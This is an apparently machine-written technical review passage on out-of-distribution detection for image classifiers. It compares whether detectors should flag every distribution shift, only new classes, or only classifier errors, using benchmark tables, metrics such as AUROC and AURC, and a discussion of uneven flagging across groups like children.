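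Their own data give less support to the argument from gradual decline. On book reviews from 2006 to 2011, MSP, ODIN, energy and last-layer Mahalanobis all stayed within seven points of chance, so they would have missed the early years of a slow change. A batch test is better suited to detecting gradual change. It is also unclear whether accuracy declined at all, since the later reviews may have been easier to classify.

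*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) gives further reasons to flag inputs from known classes. A robust classifier, one that stays accurate under a shift, is often preferable because the system can keep working, but flagging an input may be easier than classifying it correctly. Training for robustness may also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs (the evidence is mixed), whereas many detectors leave the classifier unchanged. Some shifts matter even when the classifier is right, for example if a website's operators need to know that a photograph is computer-generated. Other inputs have no single right label. A system that looks for dangerous objects might label a picture of a knife and a hat "hat" and pass it as safe.

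To test detectors on such varied inputs, Guille-Escuret and colleagues built a benchmark called BROAD. The familiar data are ImageNet-1K photographs, and twelve other datasets cover five kinds of shift:

- new classes (three datasets)
- adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the pixels designed to cause errors (two)
- synthetic images from two generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion (two)
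- blur, noise, snow and altered brightness, all at the highest of five levels (four)
- photographs that show objects from at least two known classes (one)

The table gives AUROC in per cent for a vision transformer:

| Score | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| Energy | 95.5 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
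| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 |
| Ensemble | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

The all-layer Mahalanobis score is the best of these at detecting corruptions, but it tends to rate photographs of several objects as more typical than ordinary photographs. Guille-Escuret and colleagues' ensemble is more consistent. It fits a mixture of ten Gaussians to the values of eight existing scores on familiar images, then flags unusual combinations of values. The ResNet-50 version averages only 73.9%, two points above the best single score.

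A control dataset in the same study comes closer to attribute shift. The study's photographs of several objects come from a collection called CoCo, so a detector might have reacted to the collection rather than the number of objects. To check this, Guille-Escuret and colleagues selected CoCo photographs that show only one of the relevant classes. Every detector performed close to chance on these. This supports their benchmark, but it also shows that a detector can miss a change of source when the classes stay the same.

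The study also compared detecting shifts with detecting errors. For attacks and corruptions, the detectors ranked similarly on both tasks, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues suggest that users may not have to choose between the two. This conclusion goes too far, because the error test for corruptions compares misclassified altered images only with correctly classified ordinary ones. It leaves out altered images that the classifier gets right, which are the cases in dispute. A detector could flag every snowy photograph without lowering its score on this test, even if the classifier had recognised most of the objects.

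If a classifier handles a shift well, rejecting the shifted inputs throws away correct predictions, which is the main drawback of flagging them all. Defenders of flagging can reply that a flagged input need not be rejected, since a hospital could keep the prediction and send a technician to check the machine. That works when a technician can fix the cause of the shift. It is less helpful for attributes such as age, where a perfect detector would flag even 25-year-olds if the training data included nobody of that age.

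### Tolerating the attribute and flagging only new classes

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* starts from a different premise, that the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data. The classifier should therefore answer when a known class appears in an unfamiliar style, because the correct label is still on its list. The detector should reject inputs from new classes, which have no correct label on that list.

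In the paper's medical benchmark, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 from 4,944 chest X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Another 375 chest X-rays, from two other sources, count as familiar despite the change of hospital or machine. The new classes include CT scans and 200 images from the RSNA bone-age collection, the source of Park and colleagues' hand X-rays. However, all 375 chest X-rays from the other sources show infected patients, so a classifier that answered "infected" whenever the machine was unfamiliar would get every one right. The benchmark therefore can't be used to test whether it is safe to tolerate the change.

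The paper's own detector, SEM, tries to remove style from the score. It assumes that the features $x$ consist of a semantic part $x_s$ and a style part $x_n$ that vary independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. Then

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log\frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}$$

SEM estimates $p(x)$ from the last features and $p(x_n)$ from the means and standard deviations of the channels in the network's first layer. Brightness affects those first-layer statistics directly, so SEM might learn to ignore overexposure in an X-ray, but probably not age, which changes the shape of a face more than the picture's overall statistics.

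SEM did poorly in later tests by Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), reported in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. In three tests where the new classes came from the same collection as the familiar ones or a very similar one, SEM's AUROC averaged 42.3%, compared with 91.9% for MSP. There is little difference in style to remove in these tests, so the correction can only do harm. Random noise would only pull the AUROC towards 50%, so the correction must sometimes have reversed the ranking.

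Standard detectors also do much worse when they must accept known classes in a changed style. Guglielmo and Masana measured this in 2026 with one network that classifies 200 ImageNet classes and another that classifies all 1,000. The standard and full-spectrum settings use the same new classes, but the full-spectrum setting also counts altered images of known classes as familiar. The table gives average AUROC in per cent. ReAct caps large features, GEN measures how evenly the probability is spread over the top classes, and ASH-S removes small features and enlarges the rest. The last row is Guglielmo and Masana's own rank-based method.

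| Detector | 200 classes, standard | 200 classes, full-spectrum | 1,000 classes, standard | 1,000 classes, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.5 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 66.7 |
| ReAct | 88.1 | 60.9 | 87.2 | 73.6 |
| GEN | 88.3 | 59.9 | 84.6 | 67.7 |
| ASH-S | 90.5 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 76.3 |
| Ranked activation shift | 89.5 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 70.3 |

These averages understate the problem, because the familiar data still include ordinary photographs. If $q$ is the share of altered images among the familiar data, then

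$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = (1-q)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{altered}}$$

With 200 classes, if the known-class images were split evenly between ordinary photographs and altered images, the energy score's AUROC for separating altered images from new classes would be about 30%. Whatever the split, this AUROC can't exceed 59%. For the new classes that most resemble familiar ones, the energy score's full-spectrum AUROC is only 47.6%, even with the ordinary photographs included.

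A serious objection to the position is that an input can have a correct label that the classifier can't find. In Ulmer and colleagues' study, "survived" and "died" were valid labels for newborns, but it would have been dangerous to accept predictions from models trained without newborns. The poor performance of detectors is a weaker objection, since researchers may build better ones.

Supporters could answer that the classifier is at fault and should be trained on newborns. Zhang and colleagues point to a separate field of research on making classifiers accurate under covariate shift in *OpenOOD v1.5*. This is a good answer for a developer who can collect more data, but a hospital that bought a finished classifier can't retrain it before the next newborn arrives and needs some protection in the meantime.

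### Flagging what the classifier gets wrong

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes that a detector should accept an input $x$ with correct label $y$ if the classifier $f$ labels it correctly, so that $f(x) = y$, and reject it otherwise. The detector should therefore reject every input from a new class, as well as ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

Averly and Chao treat the other two positions as special cases. Flagging every shift is right if the classifier makes no errors on ordinary inputs and gets every shifted one wrong, while tolerating every shift is right if it makes no errors on either. To show that real classifiers fit neither assumption, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP that has a similar network but was trained on much more varied images. They set the MSP threshold to accept 95% of ordinary photographs.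 The table gives the percentage of shifted images of known classes that each classifier labelled correctly and the percentage that MSP accepted.

| Shifted images | ResNet-50, correct | ResNet-50, accepted | CLIP, correct | CLIP, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs, taken a decade later | 72.4 | 93.9 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| Sketches | 24.1 | 65.7 | 35.5 | 78.4 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 36.2 | 71.6 | 60.6 | 92.3 |
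| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 0.0 | 81.5 | 22.8 | 89.5 |

The first row is the closest to attribute shift, because researchers collected those photographs about ten years after the original ones, using similar criteria. ResNet-50 classifies 72% of them correctly, so rejecting them all would discard those correct answers, and accepting them all would let through errors on the other 28%.

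The third row shows why the same picture can be acceptable for one classifier and not for another. CLIP classifies 60.6% of renditions correctly and ResNet-50 classifies 36.2% correctly, so CLIP must be right where ResNet-50 is wrong on at least 24.4% of the pictures. For a larger CLIP model with 87.7% accuracy, that minimum rises to 51.5%. No fixed list of out-of-distribution renditions could suit all three classifiers. The ages in a classifier's training data matter in the same way. A photograph of a ten-year-old may be safe for a network trained on people of all ages but risky for one trained only on 26-year-olds.

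MSP was generally the best of five scores at separating correct answers from errors on both ordinary and shifted images. Averly and Chao also found that this separation improved as classifiers became more accurate on shifted images. But part of that trend is arithmetic. They measured separation with the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted images that are correct with the share of correct images accepted. If a detector simply accepts everything and the classifier has accuracy $a$, then

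$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

On renditions this gives 0.53 for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for CLIP, although the detector has done nothing in either case.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) reach a similar position in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They point out that most researchers say their detectors are meant to catch a classifier's mistakes, but then test whether the detectors can recognise data from another source. They object that what counts as an outlier under covariate shift is highly subjective. In their example, a classifier trained to tell apes from bears receives an ape of an unfamiliar species. People can disagree about whether that ape is an outlier, but anyone who knows it is an ape can check whether the classifier was right.

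They recommend a measure called AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. To calculate it, one sorts the inputs from most to least confident, finds the error rate among the first $k$, and averages over every $k$:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident}}{k}$$

Suppose a classifier gets three of four faces right, and its error has the third-highest confidence. The error rates among the one, two, three and four most confident predictions are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC, which is their mean, is 0.146. If the error had the lowest confidence, the AURC would be 0.063, which is better. AUROC could also measure how well a score separates errors from correct answers, but a training method could raise it by making the classifier worse, since adding many obvious errors makes errors easier to detect on average. The same errors usually increase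 AURC.

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several fields on corrupted images, new classes and unfamiliar subgroups of known classes, including tissue slides from a collection built to test robustness. A simple softmax baseline, MSP, performed best overall, which agrees with Averly and Chao. MSP reflects uncertainty about the label, so it can perform poorly when tested on finding shifts but well when tested on finding errors.

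A classifier can also be right by luck, which complicates this position. The clearest example is Park and colleagues' set of 400 identical black X-rays, half of which the sex classifier gets right. Under Averly and Chao's rule, a detector should accept the 200 images classified correctly and reject the other 200, but no detector can do this because the images are identical.

Replacing the actual outcome with the probability of an error solves the problem. If an error costs $C$, a review costs $R$, and the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when

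$$P(\text{error} \mid x) > \frac{R}{C}$$

If an error is ten times as bad as a review, the detector should flag any input with more than a 10% chance of error, which includes every black X-ray. But the user then has to know the chance of error on inputs unlike the training data, where the network's confidence is an unreliable guide. The detector would also not flag an overexposed X-ray that the network still classifies correctly, so the X-ray machine could drift further before anyone reset it.

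### Measuring robustness and detection together

A shift may be harder to detect when the classifier is more robust to it. In Averly and Chao's results, CLIP recognised more renditions than ResNet-50, and MSP flagged fewer of them with CLIP (7.7%) than with ResNet-50 (28.4%). Wang and colleagues see the same conflict between robustness and detection that Li and colleagues described, but they still want detectors for covariate shift because it often lowers accuracy. For example, a car's vision system trained on daytime images may recognise objects less well at night, even if they all belong to classes it was trained on.

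To measure both goals at once, they introduce outlier-aware accuracy. At a given threshold, it counts the accepted inputs that the classifier gets right and the flagged shifted inputs that it gets wrong, then divides by the total number of inputs:

$$\text{OAA} = \frac{\text{accepted and correct} + \text{flagged, shifted and wrong}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Consider a test with 100 adults and 100 children in which the classifier is right on 95 of the adults. The result depends on how many children it gets right:

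| What the detector does | 80 children correct | 40 children correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Flags every child and no adult | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Flags only the misclassified children | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Perfect detection of the shift scores lower than no detection when the classifier is right on 80 children, but higher when it is right on only 40. They break even at 50 because a correct answer and a caught error count equally. In medicine, a caught error may be worth far more. The five misclassified adults never add to the score, because flags count only on shifted inputs.

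Wang and colleagues averaged this measure over many thresholds and compared the results with ordinary shift detection:

| Score | Detecting renditions (AUROC, %) | Detecting corruptions (AUROC, %) | Mean outlier-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.5 | 64.6 | 0.661 |
| Energy | 87.0 | 68.1 | 0.655 |

Energy detects the shift better, but MSP scores slightly higher when the metric takes correct answers into account. The difference of 0.006 is too small to decide between them, and the average gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as ones that reject almost every input.

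### Two ten-year-old girls

Suppose the network trained on 26-year-olds receives photographs of two ten-year-old girls. It correctly classifies the first as female and misclassifies the second as male. A user who wants to know about every shift would flag both photographs, one who wants to find new classes would flag neither, and one who wants to catch errors would flag only the second.

The choice also determines how one should judge a given detector. In an invented example, a network classifies 800 of 1,000 ten-year-olds correctly, and a detector flags 10% of the correct cases and 50% of the errors. That makes 80 + 100 = 180 flags, or 18%, which is similar to the hit rates of MSP on somewhat older and younger children.

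| Aim | First girl (correct) | Second girl (misclassified) | Meaning of the 180 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every shift | Flag | Flag | 180 children found, 820 missed |
| Find new classes | Accept | Accept | 180 false alarms |
| Find errors | Accept | Flag | 100 errors caught, 100 missed, 80 false alarms |

Which published AUROC is better depends on whether the detector should flag age. For children aged 9 to 11, Park and colleagues report 77.9% for MSP and 56.0% for the last-layer Mahalanobis score. MSP is clearly better for finding children. If the detector should ignore age, the ideal AUROC is 50%, so the Mahalanobis score is better. Neither figure measures how well the score separates children the network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.

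Even a score suited to the third aim could miss the second girl, for example if her very short hair puts her features deep inside the male cluster.

### When the flags fall on one group

If the attribute is age, dialect or ethnicity, the flags fall mostly on one group, and the effect on that group depends on what happens after a flag. A flag can lead to a doctor's second opinion, which may benefit the patient, or to a long wait or a refusal.

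Suppose a hospital uses a classifier trained on adults to process 1,000 X-rays a day, 100 of them from children. An age detector that flags every child and 5% of adults would send 145 X-rays a day to a radiologist, 100 from children and 45 from adults. If the radiologist can review only 60 a day, the backlog grows by 85 every day, and most of the X-rays in it are from children. If the classifier would have been right for 90 of the 100 children, most of them wait for a review that doesn't change the result. If an online service used a similar detector and refused every flagged face, it would exclude all children.

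Flagging only errors reduces this burden but doesn't make it equal. If $e$ is a group's error rate, $h$ the share of errors that the detector catches, and $b$ the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{share of the group flagged} = he + b(1-e)$$

Let the detector treat both groups alike, with $h = 80\%$ and $b = 5\%$, and let the classifier be wrong for 5% of adults and 20% of children:

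| Group | Flagged (%) | Errors among accepted answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Children | 20.0 | 5.0 |

Children are more than twice as likely as adults to face a review, and the answers the hospital accepts for them are still wrong more than four times as often. Making the flag rates equal would mean either reviewing fewer children and accepting more errors, or reviewing more adults for little benefit. Changing the threshold would not fix the underlying problem, which is that the classifier has a higher error rate for children.

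A detector that ignores the attribute avoids flagging some groups more than others, but it can hide differences in accuracy between them. For example, Koch and colleagues' retinal classifier missed far more cases in some ethnic groups than in others, and a detector that ignored ethnicity would give patients in the worst-served group no extra warning. A detector that is sensitive to the attribute can instead flag inputs unnecessarily. A perplexity-based detector, for instance, could send inputs in African American English to review even when the model had interpreted them correctly.

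A hospital could flag an unfamiliar group at first and have radiologists review the flagged images to find out whether the flags are necessary. If they check 100 children's X-rays and find no errors by the classifier, the true error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence, and the hospital might reasonably stop flagging children. If they find 20 errors, the hospital has good reason to keep flagging children and to train the classifier on them. The 100 X-rays must be a fair sample of all the children's X-rays, because if a detector flags only the strangest images, the classifier will probably look worse on children than it is.
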